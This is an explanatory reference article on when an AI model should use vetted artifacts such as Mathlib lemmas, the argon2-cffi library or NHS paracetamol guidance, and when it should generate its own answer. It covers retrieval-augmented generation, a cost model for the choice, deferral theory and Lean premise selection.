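# When an AI assistant should retrieve a vetted artifact rather than generate a new one

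## What a vetted artifact is and how an assistant uses one

A vetted artifact is a proof, definition, piece of code, guideline or standard that people or machines other than the assistant have checked, and that has a stable name and version. People have long relied on these artifacts. Few programmers write their own encryption, and few doctors derive a drug's dose from first principles. AI assistants, the chatbots and programming tools that run on large language models, now do much of the same work. Generating means producing a new answer, proof or program instead of using an existing artifact. An assistant can generate a proof or function in seconds, which makes it tempting to skip the search for an existing one.

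### Three requests

Three small requests will serve as running examples.

| Request | Retrieved answer | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | `exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes n` | A new proof of many lines: multiply the given primes, add 1, take a prime factor, show that it is new |
| Store users' passwords | `PasswordHasher().hash(password)`, from a maintained library | A function of the model's own, for example one that applies SHA-256 to the password |
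| State the adult dose of paracetamol | One or two 500 mg tablets, at least 4 hours apart, at most 8 in 24 hours, with the health service's page | Figures from memory, perhaps the same ones, with no page behind them |

The retrieved proof takes one line because the full proof is already in Mathlib, a large library of human-reviewed mathematics for Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies proofs. *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, an entry in the Mathlib search engine LeanSearch, gives the theorem that for every natural number n there is a prime p with n ≤ p. The stored proof takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If that factor were smaller than n, it would divide n! and therefore also 1, which no prime does. The Zuse Institute Berlin, or ZIB (2024), published a separately written Lean proof, much like what a model would generate, that starts from a finite set of primes and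 finds one outside the set. Both proofs are correct and use the same idea, but they prove different statements. A longer argument that needs a prime at least as large as n would need an extra step to use ZIB's version.

A well-designed site stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing likely ones and comparing the results. A salt, a random value stored beside each hash, forces the thief to attack every account separately, and a deliberately slow or memory-intensive hash function increases the computing resources each guess requires. *How to Hash a Password*, a page in the manual for the Python library argon2-cffi, shows how to do all of this in about three lines of code, with each check taking 40 to 50 milliseconds.

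What a model writes instead depends on the model. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 programming prompts to seven older tools, GPT-4o and Claude 3 among them, and counted 210 cases of badly protected credentials. Most of these involved passwords in plain text. Many of the programs that did hash used SHA-256, a sound function built for speed and so a poor choice here, and many left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one. (GPT-4o did the detecting for this category, so the count is rough.)

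More recent models do far better. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected 41 password-hashing programs from models with downloadable weights. All of them used a strong scheme, compared with one of only six answers (17%) from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Rashidi found that the models outperformed the human answers where the safe practice is a well-known library call, most clearly in hashing. The model generated the program but used a vetted artifact inside it, which it recalled from memory.

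Even the dose, which looks like the easiest of the three, may depend on the person's weight. The NHS, Britain's public health service, publishes the figures in the table, and a model would probably reproduce them correctly because the drug is so common. But the same NHS page warns that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. An assistant that repeats the tablet counts to an adult who weighs 45 kg may therefore give the wrong answer, even though it quotes its source accurately.

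That last case is a failure of fit. An artifact fits when it answers the task at hand and its assumptions, version and scope match that task. Deference means using a vetted artifact where the model could have generated its own answer. Over-deference is using an artifact that is wrong or does not fit, as with the 45 kg adult. Under-deference is failing to use one that is right and fits, as when a model writes its own SHA-256 routine in a project that already has argon2-cffi installed.

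### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, using the text so far and billions of numbers called weights, which it learned in training, and picks one. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights without looking anything up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits of this knowledge. It stops changing when training ends, it can be incomplete or wrong, and the model cannot point to the passage that supports a right answer. As an example of the first limit, Mathlib's *Infinitude of the primes* records that the library's maintainers deprecated the name of a companion theorem in the same file on 9 July 2026. A model that finished training before then has only the old name in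 its weights.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gets around the freezing by searching a collection of documents and placing the results in the model's input before it answers. The details vary a good deal, but the usual order is this:

1. Index. Before any question arrives, a program converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into passages, or chunks. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* advises small overlaps between chunks, so that context survives the cut, and keeping headings, dates and authors alongside. The program then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together.
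2. Query. The system turns the user's question into one or more searches. It may reword the question, split it into parts, or draft a hypothetical answer and look for text that resembles the draft.
3. Ranking. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes the standard method. The system embeds the query with the same model, scores each chunk by a measure such as cosine similarity, $\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$, where $q$ and $c$ are the two embeddings, and keeps the $k$ highest. Keyword search is the older alternative. It suits exact names like `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` but misses paraphrases, and many systems run both.
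4. Insertion. The system removes duplicates and puts the remaining chunks into the model's input beside the question.
5. Answer. The model writes its reply with the chunks in view, ideally with a citation for each claim.

The model's weights do not change, and it still generates the answer token by token, so it can depart from the retrieved passage. A chunk from a good source can also lack important information. On the NHS page, the warning about body weight comes before the heading that introduces the tablet counts, so a system that splits documents at their headings could retrieve the counts without the warning.

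The designer of a fixed RAG pipeline decides when it searches. Tang and colleagues contrast this with an agent, where the model chooses during the task whether to search, what for, and how often. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a repository (a project's folder of files and their history) over many steps. If asked to add a login page, it might list the project's files, read the existing user table, write a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again. It can also open a library's documentation or install a new dependency, which is an outside package that the program imports. So a coding agent can find a vetted artifact in its weights, in the repository, or through a search, and it may use the one in the repository without being asked to retrieve anything.

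### Three kinds of vetting

"Checked" can refer to quite different procedures, of which Mathlib's is the strictest. Under the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, a change enters the main version only after automated tests pass and maintainers approve it, and no proof may contain a `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step. The checker verifies that each proof establishes its statement, but not that a definition captures the concept its author had in mind. People have to judge that, and the community's *Mathlib's values* describes this as perhaps the most important function of review. Reviewers also ask whether the library already has the result under another name, and whether a new definition is the best way to formalise the concept, a question the community's *Pull Request Review Guide* marks as very difficult.

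This review depends on scarce labour. Rothgang's seminar slides, *Growing mathlib*, list about 230,000 theorems and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom can accept a contribution, and *MathlibPR* describes human review as the current bottleneck on the library's growth. Each review also applies to a particular version of the library. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib* that maintainers constantly rename and generalise results, so code written for one version may not compile with the next. After a renaming, the old name keeps working for several months and triggers a warning that points to the new one. Review and maintenance make a lemma reliable, but the user still has to decide whether it is the one the task needs.

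Vetting is looser for a maintained software library. Other programmers read the changes, automated tests run the code on chosen inputs, and years of use turn up faults that both missed. This gives good evidence, though not proof, that the code behaves as documented in the cases people have tried, and much weaker evidence about other cases. The user's case may be one of those others. For example, argon2-cffi's manual warns that the default memory requirement of 64 MB can make a program appear to freeze inside a small container (an isolated environment with limited memory). The library's own dependencies are another gap. *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* (Mikkonen and Taivalsaari, 2025) points out that one imported component may pull in hundreds or thousands of others, which the developer has never looked at.

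They also observe that developers increasingly pick components by popularity, which is easy to mistake for long use. Long use counts as vetting only if someone fixes the problems users find. Rashidi's typical human answer on password hashing recommends a fast general-purpose hash, and Rashidi attributes the answer's votes to its age. The votes show that it once helped people, but nobody had to re-examine it when the advice changed. An old forum answer is therefore not a vetted artifact, however popular it is.

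Guidelines and standards are vetted in a third way, by expert agreement. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require websites to salt passwords and hash them with a suitable scheme, and recommend increasing the computation each hash takes as computers get faster. A draft from the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, rules out fast functions such as SHA-256 for hashing passwords. A computer can't test a document like this by running it. Expert agreement shows that qualified people considered the question and settled on a rule for the ordinary case. It doesn't show whether a particular program follows the rule or whether a particular person's case is ordinary.

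The two sorts of artifact can support each other. argon2-cffi's *Choosing Parameters* explains that the library offers ready-made settings from RFC 9106, the published specification for its hashing method, so a programmer who accepts them gets both an expert recommendation and working code. But a library that works well may still lack the recommendation a particular user needs. NIST recommends schemes from its own approved publications, so an American agency would have to check whether they include Argon2 before relying on the library.

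Medical leaflets show how much agreement to expect from this kind of source. The NHS page, *Patient Leaflet* (2024) from the British pharmacy chain Boots, and the leaflet by NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, all give a maximum of eight 500 mg tablets a day. Boots advises taking doses every four to six hours, while the NHS gives a minimum gap of four hours. The NHS Fife leaflet has a review date of March 2026 but remains in force after that until the next version appears. A past review date therefore does not by itself make the advice invalid, but it is a reason for an assistant to look for a newer version.

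### From citing to generating

The more an assistant changes an artifact it has found, the less of the result the original check covers.

To cite an artifact, an assistant names it and reports its content. The experts behind the NHS page checked the page but not the assistant's summary, so their review would not catch the assistant writing "grams" instead of "tablets". A precise citation at least lets the reader catch the error. This is one use of provenance, the record of where an artifact came from, who checked it, which version was used and what was changed.

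Calling an artifact runs the checked thing itself, as when a program imports argon2-cffi or a proof invokes `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` by name. The caller is responsible only for the inputs, the settings and the choice of artifact. argon2-cffi's *API Reference* records that version 18.2.0 changed the default variant of the method from Argon2i to Argon2id, as the specification, then in draft, advised, and that version 21.2.0 changed the defaults again. A site that calls the library gets such changes from the maintainers when it upgrades, along with a function that reports which stored hashes need renewing. But an upgrade can also bring in a fault, or malicious code that someone has planted. Planting false or malicious content in a source that a model or program will draw on is called poisoning.

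An exact copy of an artifact is as good as the original when it is made, provided that everything it depends on is included, but it doesn't receive later updates. Someone who pasted the library's source into a project before version 18.2.0 would still have Argon2i as the default today, and would not learn of the change through an upgrade.

Adapting an artifact means making any edit to the copy, and the original check does not cover the edited version. The edit may be an improvement, and a small one may be easy to inspect, but keeping the old name on the edited copy misleads the next reader. This is less of a problem in Lean, because if an assistant changes a Mathlib proof, the checker can verify the new version within seconds. But if the edit changed a definition or the statement of the theorem, a person still has to judge whether it means what it should.

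A newly generated artifact has not been checked. Mikkonen and Taivalsaari treat generation as a new form of software reuse, since the model recombines what it learned from existing programs. In their view, developers now trust an "oracle" whose workings they cannot see, instead of components already known to work elsewhere. How much that matters depends on what checks are available afterwards. A generated Lean proof can go through the same checker as Mathlib's own proofs, and a programmer can write tests for a generated function, though tests tend to miss dangers nobody thought of. The models in Rashidi's study handled password hashing reliably but often generated code that fetched a user-supplied web address without validating it, because nothing in the prompt mentioned the risk. There is no checker or test for a generated dose, so the practical way to verify it is to look up the guideline.

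## When retrieving is the better choice

Searching for an artifact takes effort and may turn up the wrong one, while a generated answer may contain an error that nobody catches. One way to choose is to estimate the effort and the likely harm from mistakes for each option, then take the one with the lower total. The rule below is a simple model made for this reference, not a published result, and its numbers are illustrative.

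### What each choice costs

To generate an answer, the assistant pays $g$ for writing and checking it. The answer contains a serious error with probability $e$, and the check catches a share $c$ of such errors, so an error slips through with probability $e(1-c)$. If an undetected error costs $L$, the expected cost of generating is

$$G = g + L\,e(1-c)$$

Retrieving always costs $r$, the effort of finding an artifact and integrating it into the work. After that there are three possibilities:

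- The artifact fits, with probability $f$. The assistant uses it and loses $L$ only if the artifact is itself wrong, which has probability $a$.
- The artifact doesn't fit and the assistant fails to notice. If $u$ is the chance of missing a misfit, this has probability $(1-f)u$, and it costs $L$.
- The artifact doesn't fit and the assistant notices, with probability $(1-f)(1-u)$. It then has to generate an answer after all, at a further cost of $G$. A search that finds nothing belongs here too.

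Adding these up gives

$$R = r + L\,[f a + (1-f)u] + (1-f)(1-u)\,G$$

and the assistant should retrieve when $R$ is below $G$.

Suppose the initial cost is 5 for generating ($g=5$) and 10 for retrieving ($r=10$). Suppose also that 2% of generated answers contain a serious error ($e=0.02$) and that the check catches half of these ($c=0.5$). Finally, suppose that 90% of retrieved artifacts fit ($f=0.9$) and that one in a thousand of those that fit is wrong ($a=0.001$).

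| Loss from an undetected error ($L$) | Share of misfits missed ($u$) | Generating ($G$) | Retrieving ($R$) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 105 | about 49 | Retrieving |
| 10,000 | 20% | 105 | about 227 | Generating |
| 100 | 2% | 6 | about 11 | Generating |

The total of 49 consists of 10 for the search, 29 for expected losses and about 10 for the times when the assistant has to generate anyway. If the assistant misses 20% of misfits instead of 2%, the expected losses rise from 29 to 209, and retrieving becomes much worse than generating. The two options are equally good when $u$ is about 7.6%.

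If an assistant misses a fifth of the artifacts that don't fit the task, retrieving is worse than generating at any value of $L$. About 2.3% of the artifacts it uses would be wrong for the task, while 1% of generated answers contain an undetected error. The common advice to look things up when the stakes are high therefore assumes that the assistant can tell when it has found the wrong thing. An assistant that gives the standard paracetamol dose to the 45 kg adult has failed to notice that the dose doesn't fit the patient.

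For an assistant that misses only 2% of misfits, the stakes do matter, and retrieving becomes the better choice once $L$ passes about 900. *Surviving Software Dependencies*, an article by a developer who worked on the Go programming language, uses an earlier formula of this kind, which adds up each bad outcome's cost times its probability to get the cost of a bad dependency. In a hobby project most bad outcomes cost almost nothing, so the probabilities hardly matter, but a bug in production software can expose customers' data or put a company out of business.

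### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the time the assistant spends checking but not the time a person later spends auditing the result. An auditor who sees `PasswordHasher().hash(password)` has to confirm that the call is right and the library is current. If the assistant wrote its own hashing function, the auditor has to read all of it, and the next project's version will be different. In the example with $L=100$, an extra 6 units of auditing for each generated answer would be enough to make retrieving the better choice.

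The cost of verifying generated work may become more important. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while scarce expertise and slow feedback raise the cost of verifying the result, which gives firms a strong incentive to deploy unverified work. Mikkonen and Taivalsaari similarly argue that an experienced developer can judge a small piece of generated code, but perhaps not an entire generated system.

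The argument that retrieval makes auditing easier depends, however, on the auditor being able to rely on other people's review of the library. An auditor who can't may have more to read if the assistant retrieves the library than if it writes new code. *Surviving Software Dependencies* recommends inspecting a package and its indirect dependencies, ideally all of them. Singla and Davis (2026), in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, had a coding agent replace packages with local code that did only what each project needed. The packages offered callers an average of 82 functions and other items, while the replacements offered fewer than six.

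$g$ and $r$ also leave out upkeep, because they cover only the day the code is added. Swanson (2026), in *With AI, it's Cheap to Reinvent. But, Maintenance doesn't go away*, accepts that an agent can write a cache or a scheduler in minutes, but points out that someone still has to maintain it. A copy also misses later fixes to the original. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, gives the example of vinext, a rebuild of the web framework Next.js by the internet company Cloudflare. In its first week, one security firm found 24 vulnerabilities, including one that leaked users' sessions. Cloudflare now has agents that follow changes to Next.js every day, which reduces the work of upkeep, but vinext still depends on the people who maintain Next.js. Upkeep matters much less for a small function that is already finished. *Surviving Software Dependencies* cites a package on npm, the main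 registry for JavaScript code, that consists of one short function and may never need another change.

A flaw in a shared artifact reaches all of its users at once. If 1,000 websites each generate their own password function, with the example's 1% chance of an undetected error, and the errors are independent, about ten sites will have a flaw, probably not the same one. If all 1,000 use one library with a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the expected number of flawed sites is only one, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every site fails together. Something similar happened in March 2016, when left-pad, an eight-line package, was deleted from npm by its author. This broke the builds of most users of Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Many had never heard of left-pad, because they depended on it only through other packages. However, one repair to a shared library can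 also fix every site that upgrades. Generated functions are also less independent than the example assumes, since many come from the same few models and may repeat the same mistake.

The formula doesn't include credit to authors either, and retrieving doesn't guarantee it. *Open Source Is Rocket Fuel for AI Agents* (Rimet, 2026) reports that use of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, tripled while visits to its documentation fell by about 40% and revenue by about 80%, because the agents using it don't see sponsorship buttons. Generating raises a different problem. In *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, Valim (2026) asks whether people will still work together on a common solution if an agent can build exactly what one person needs. If they stop, future artifacts will contain more errors and fit fewer tasks, and an assistant that compares $G$ and $R$ for one request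 doesn't account for this.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

In 1970 Chow studied this decision for a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty $d$. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule as a theorem, that the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least $d$. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the classifier only has to determine which side of the threshold this probability is on, since the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

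*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating in the prompt how confident a language model must be before it answers. Suppose this confidence target is $t$, and a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 points at a target of 90%. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score from answering is $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to follow different targets.

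Without such instructions, a model's threshold for declining to answer may be badly placed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a fairly small open model, tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would make sense if declining were about 61% as bad as making an error, but declining is much less bad than that when the model could look the answer up. When the prompt did set a threshold, the model's confidence affected its decisions only about two-thirds as much as it should have.

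Chow also assumed that the classifier has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Comparing $G$ and $R$ also depends on good estimates, and $u$ is especially hard to estimate because an assistant cannot directly count the misfits it failed to notice.

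Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, whoever takes over the question. Learning to defer replaces that fixed cost with an expert who can also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if every error costs the same, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow an extra charge for consulting the expert. The cost formula reduces to their rule if generating is free and unchecked ($g=0$, $c=0$) and the assistant never notices a misfit ($u=1$). It should then retrieve when

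$$\frac{r}{L} + f a + (1-f) < e$$

The left side is the artifact's total chance of being wrong for the task, plus the cost of the search relative to the loss. The full formula favours searching more, because an assistant can read an artifact before using it, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's system accepts whatever the expert decides.

They also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add deferral later. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on everything may do badly on both groups, but one trained on the smaller group can handle it well and leave the rest to the expert. By analogy, a model that can always call Mathlib would gain most from practicing on what Mathlib lacks.

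An assistant may also use a retrieved text as advice when writing its own answer. Montreuil et al. (2026) prove in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that a source is worth consulting exactly when the expected reduction in loss exceeds its fee. The reduction depends on the model using the source, since the same source may correct one model's mistake but add little to another's prediction.

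Checking also takes effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. More checking catches more errors, but it takes more effort and has diminishing returns, so in the formula a higher $c$ also means a higher $g$. They prove that a tiny difference in checking ability can change the best policy completely, for example from checking the AI's work to not checking it.

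In the same model, the worker and the employer value success and failure differently, so a choice that is rational for the worker can harm the employer. An assistant faces a similar problem when it sets $L$. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that users, not the developer, suffer the consequences of bugs. A developer who counts only the company's own losses will set $L$ too low, and so may generate code when a library would serve users better.

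### Whether better models need libraries less

As models improve, the error rate $e$ falls and a library prevents less loss, while the effort of finding and integrating it may stay the same. In the example with $L=10{,}000$ and $u=0.02$, generating becomes the better choice once $e$ drops from 2% to below about 0.8%, or once the check catches more than about 81% of errors. Current models may well meet those conditions for small, familiar functions. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a library author who believes that language models have ended the era of small, low-value libraries.

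Huntley, a software engineer, goes further in an essay quoted in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries*. He argues that if a task is common enough to have a trustworthy package, it is also common in the training data, so a model can write the code itself. That is a good reason to expect a low $e$ on common tasks. But common tasks also tend to have well-tested packages that fit most users, so $a$ is low and $f$ is high. Rashidi's models hashed passwords well by calling such packages. Even Huntley would not generate a replacement for large shared projects such as the video tool FFmpeg or the machine-learning library PyTorch.

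Singla and Davis provide the most direct evidence for generating. They chose nine JavaScript packages and, for each, 20 projects that used it and passed their own tests. Claude Opus then removed the package from each project and wrote a local replacement. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that had passed before still passed. Across all the projects, 99.8% of 64,634 checks still passed. The 14 failures came mostly from subtle behaviour, such as how a version-numbering package orders pre-release versions.

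The tests caught those 14 failures, about 8% of the cases, so the failures add to $g$ and not to the loss. $L$ multiplies the errors that the tests missed, which the experiment could not count. Singla and Davis similarly limit their recommendation of regeneration to narrow, stable and well-tested uses, and consider it riskier for security-sensitive logic.

Retrieving an existing tool is sometimes a lot of trouble. Singla and Davis needed to convert mathematical notation for Microsoft Office, and the existing converters would have brought licensing questions, a vetting process and a bulky Java installation. Claude wrote a converter in an hour, with about 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 of tests, and it passed their validation examples on the first try. Programmers also chose to write their own tools before AI. *Surviving Software Dependencies* describes how the developers of Google Code Search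 planned to use PCRE, a popular text-matching library, until they learned of its history of security bugs and found it 70 times slower than the fastest alternative on a basic test. They eventually wrote their own library, RE2, and published it for others to use.

A library that fits well can also cost less from the start. Rimet had Claude Code build the same administration site three times from one specification. At Claude Sonnet prices, building from scratch cost €2.99. Using react-admin, a framework for such sites, cost €2.24. Using the component collection shadcn/ui cost €4.11, partly because it copies its code into the project, which the model then has to read. Rimet's company maintains react-admin, though he fixed the protocol in advance and published the data. In an earlier run, before the agent had a tool for searching the documentation, the react-admin version took longer than building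 from scratch. So $r$ may be above or below $g$, depending on the library and its documentation. The difference here was under two euros either way, far less than the loss from a serious bug.

Machine checking that takes little effort is a stronger argument for generating, because it raises $c$ as well as lowering $e$. Kleppmann reports that proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line. For most software, the bugs cost less than such a proof would have. Language models are now making these proofs much cheaper, and a proof checker rejects any invalid attempt. Kleppmann would prefer generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

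Suppose the check is perfect and the assistant applies it to retrieved artifacts as well. All the loss terms vanish, and the rule becomes: retrieve when $r < f g$. Only effort matters now, and with the example's numbers (10 against 4.5) generating wins. But $g$ can be enormous. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) puts Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem at 13 million lines, and someone who needs the theorem as one step in an argument would much rather import it. (The post is about a Lean bug, since patched, that let a false proof appear checked, so even Lean's $c$ is not exactly 1.)

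The main reply to the argument from machine checking is that a check is only as good as the specification it checks against. For example, Lean (2026), in slides on the language, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed its test suite and proved the translation correct. A main theorem establishes that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that copied the file without compressing it, so the tests still matter.

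kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the result, in which an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the application code. It did crash the part that reads archive files, which had no specification at all, by giving it a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes. It also found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. In the formula's terms, $c$ was close to 1 for the properties someone had thought to state and zero for the rest, and the generated program still inherited a flaw from a shared artifact.

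Specifications can also be wrong, including ones that people wrote and published for others to use. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in a benchmark for verified code, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Where the starting material was sound, the best AI system wrote and proved a correct program up to 96% of the time. The errors support the reply, since a proof against any of those 80 specifications could certify the wrong program. They also count against assuming that a published artifact has a low $a$.

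Better checkers will not remove this difficulty. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with perfect automatic checking, a person must still decide what the output should be. But retrieving requires that work too, because nobody can judge whether an artifact fits a task without knowing what the task requires. A vague request therefore lowers $c$ and raises $u$, and this argument does not always favour retrieving.

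The case for retrieving is strongest when the artifact contains knowledge that the user could not have put into a specification. Singla and Davis note that a widely used package accumulates tests, documentation and decisions about odd cases, while a generated replacement captures only the part one project uses, as it stood when the replacement was generated. For example, a test that users can log in passes whether the site stores passwords with Argon2 or plain SHA-256, so unless someone already knows to test for a slow, salted hash, $c$ is zero for the error that matters most.

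## How Mathlib lemmas are found and what the library adds to a checked proof

The case for retrieval is hardest to make in formal mathematics, because Lean can check any proof an assistant writes. An assistant that fails to find a lemma in Mathlib can often prove it again, so searching the library is worthwhile only if it offers something besides correct proofs. It might save effort, or it might supply good definitions, since Lean does not check whether a definition captures the intended concept.

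### How a search for lemmas works

A premise is a definition or theorem that a proof relies on, and premise selection is the task of picking useful premises from a library. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A proof that needs this inequality can cite the library's version if the person or model writing the proof can find it.

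The lemmas that help prove a claim may look nothing like the claim itself. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of proving that $\frac{x^p-1}{x-1}$ does not factor over the integers when $p$ is prime. The textbook proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion, but Mathlib has three lemmas that give a shorter proof. One equates the fraction with $1+x+\dots+x^{p-1}$, another identifies that sum as a "cyclotomic" polynomial, and a third establishes that cyclotomic polynomials don't factor. The lemmas are in distant files, and the original claim doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials.

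Most systems search in roughly this order:

1. Describe. A program writes out every library entry as text. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *PREMISE SELECTION FOR A LEAN HAMMER*, use each entry's documentation, name and full type. Gao and colleagues also have a language model describe each entry in plain words, starting from the basic definitions so that later descriptions can build on them.
2. Embed. A neural network called an encoder computes an embedding of every entry once, and the program stores the results.
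3. Rank. The same encoder processes the goal, which is whatever the proof still has to establish. The program then sorts the entries by cosine similarity to the goal. It considers only entries that the file imports or that come earlier in the file, so a theorem can't end up in its own proof.
4. Rerank. A second model reads the goal and one candidate together and scores the pair. This is too slow for the whole library, so Gao and colleagues apply it only to the top 50.
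5. Prove. A language model or a conventional search program receives the best entries and tries to build a proof, which Lean checks.

Reranking helps some systems more than others. For Gao and colleagues, it raised the share of searches with the right entry in the top ten from 65.7% to 78.0%. Zhu and colleagues saw no benefit in early experiments, because their prover takes at least 16 premises at a time and can ignore irrelevant ones.

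That tolerance comes from the checker. If a prover applies a lemma whose assumptions don't hold, Lean rejects the proof, so a lemma that doesn't fit only wastes time. In the cost formula, $u$ (the chance of missing a misfit) is close to zero for lemmas used inside a proof. Designers of premise selectors therefore care most about recall, the share of needed premises that the list includes.

Training adjusts the encoder so that a goal ends up close to the premises that people used to prove it, even when the wording differs. The usual method is contrastive. For a goal $s$, a premise $p^+$ that the proof did use, and a set $N$ of premises that it didn't, the loss is

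$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{p^-\in N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose the right lemma has a similarity of 0.6, a single wrong one has 0.5, and $\tau$ is 0.05, the value Zhu and colleagues use. The exponents are then 12 and 10, the fraction is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the two lemmas were equally similar to the goal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over millions of such pairs.

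Most of the wrong examples can come from the premises of other proofs in the same training batch, so they need no separate collection. But a popular lemma may be right for several goals in the batch, and Zhu and colleagues leave it out of the sum in those cases. They also add random Mathlib entries, because many lemmas appear in no proof and would otherwise never come up in training. Without the random entries, recall in the top 32 fell from 71.9% to 59.5%.

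### How much retrieval helps a prover

Zhu and colleagues built their selector, LeanPremise, for LeanHammer. A hammer is a tool that automatically fills small gaps in a proof. LeanHammer gives the selected premises to a search program inside Lean. It also translates the premises and the goal for an external automatic prover. When the external prover succeeds, LeanHammer uses the premises from that proof to build one that Lean can check.

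On 500 Mathlib theorems that Zhu and colleagues had kept out of training, the default version proved 16.9% with no premises and 30.1% with premises from LeanPremise. It proved 41.0% when given the premises from the human-written proofs, a stand-in for perfect search. Better search might therefore add about 11 points, and most of the remaining theorems would need a better prover. With premises from an earlier system, ReProver, the rate fell to 12.0%, lower than with no premises, probably because irrelevant premises used up the search time.

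LeanPremise can also embed lemmas that a user has just written. This matters for projects outside Mathlib, which rely heavily on their own lemmas. Across six such projects, its premises raised the average proof rate from 14.9% to 20.7%.

LeanSearch v2 has a reasoning mode that looks for the whole set of lemmas a theorem's proof will need. A language model first sketches a proof, without naming any lemmas, and writes a search query for each step. The search engine returns candidates for each query, and a second model removes the irrelevant ones, even if none remain. The first model then judges whether the library can support the sketch as a whole. If it can't, the model notes which steps failed and revises the sketch, up to three times. An empty result is useful because it suggests that Mathlib lacks the lemma and that the proof should take another route.

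Gao and colleagues tested this mode on 69 theorems from accepted contributions to Mathlib. For each theorem, they grouped the lemmas that could do the same job, then counted how many groups had a member in the first ten results. Reasoning mode found 46.1% of the groups, compared with 38.0% for the best competing system. The best conventional premise selector found 9.3%, though it was designed for single proof steps rather than whole theorems. Reasoning mode returned everything needed for a complete proof in its first ten results for only 30.4% of the theorems.

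Claude Sonnet 4.5 then followed a fixed routine of attempting a proof, reading Lean's error messages and trying again, for up to eight rounds. Out of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, it solved 4 without retrieval, 16 with the best competing retriever and 20 with reasoning mode. The 16-problem gain of reasoning mode over no retrieval is too large to be chance, but its four-problem lead over the competing retriever could easily be chance.

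Rare and new lemmas are especially hard to find. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate that the most-used tenth of Mathlib's entries receives 56% of all references, and they argue that selectors fill their lists with these famous results. A prover has probably memorised them, so the list adds little, while a lemma contributed last month is missed.

Chen and colleagues' own selector, DAPS, adds information about each candidate's neighbours in the dependency network, such as which entries it uses and how many others use it. During training, it also pulls all of a proof's premises towards the goal as a group. On files held out of training, DAPS placed 78.7% of the needed premises in its top 16, compared with 67.3% for LeanHammer's selector. Its top 32 included 50.1% of the rarest premises, compared with 39.4% for LeanHammer's, and 91.6% of the most common, compared with 89.3%. But on theorems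 sampled at random from files that also appeared in training, LeanHammer's selector did about as well as DAPS across premise frequencies and slightly better on the rarest premises.

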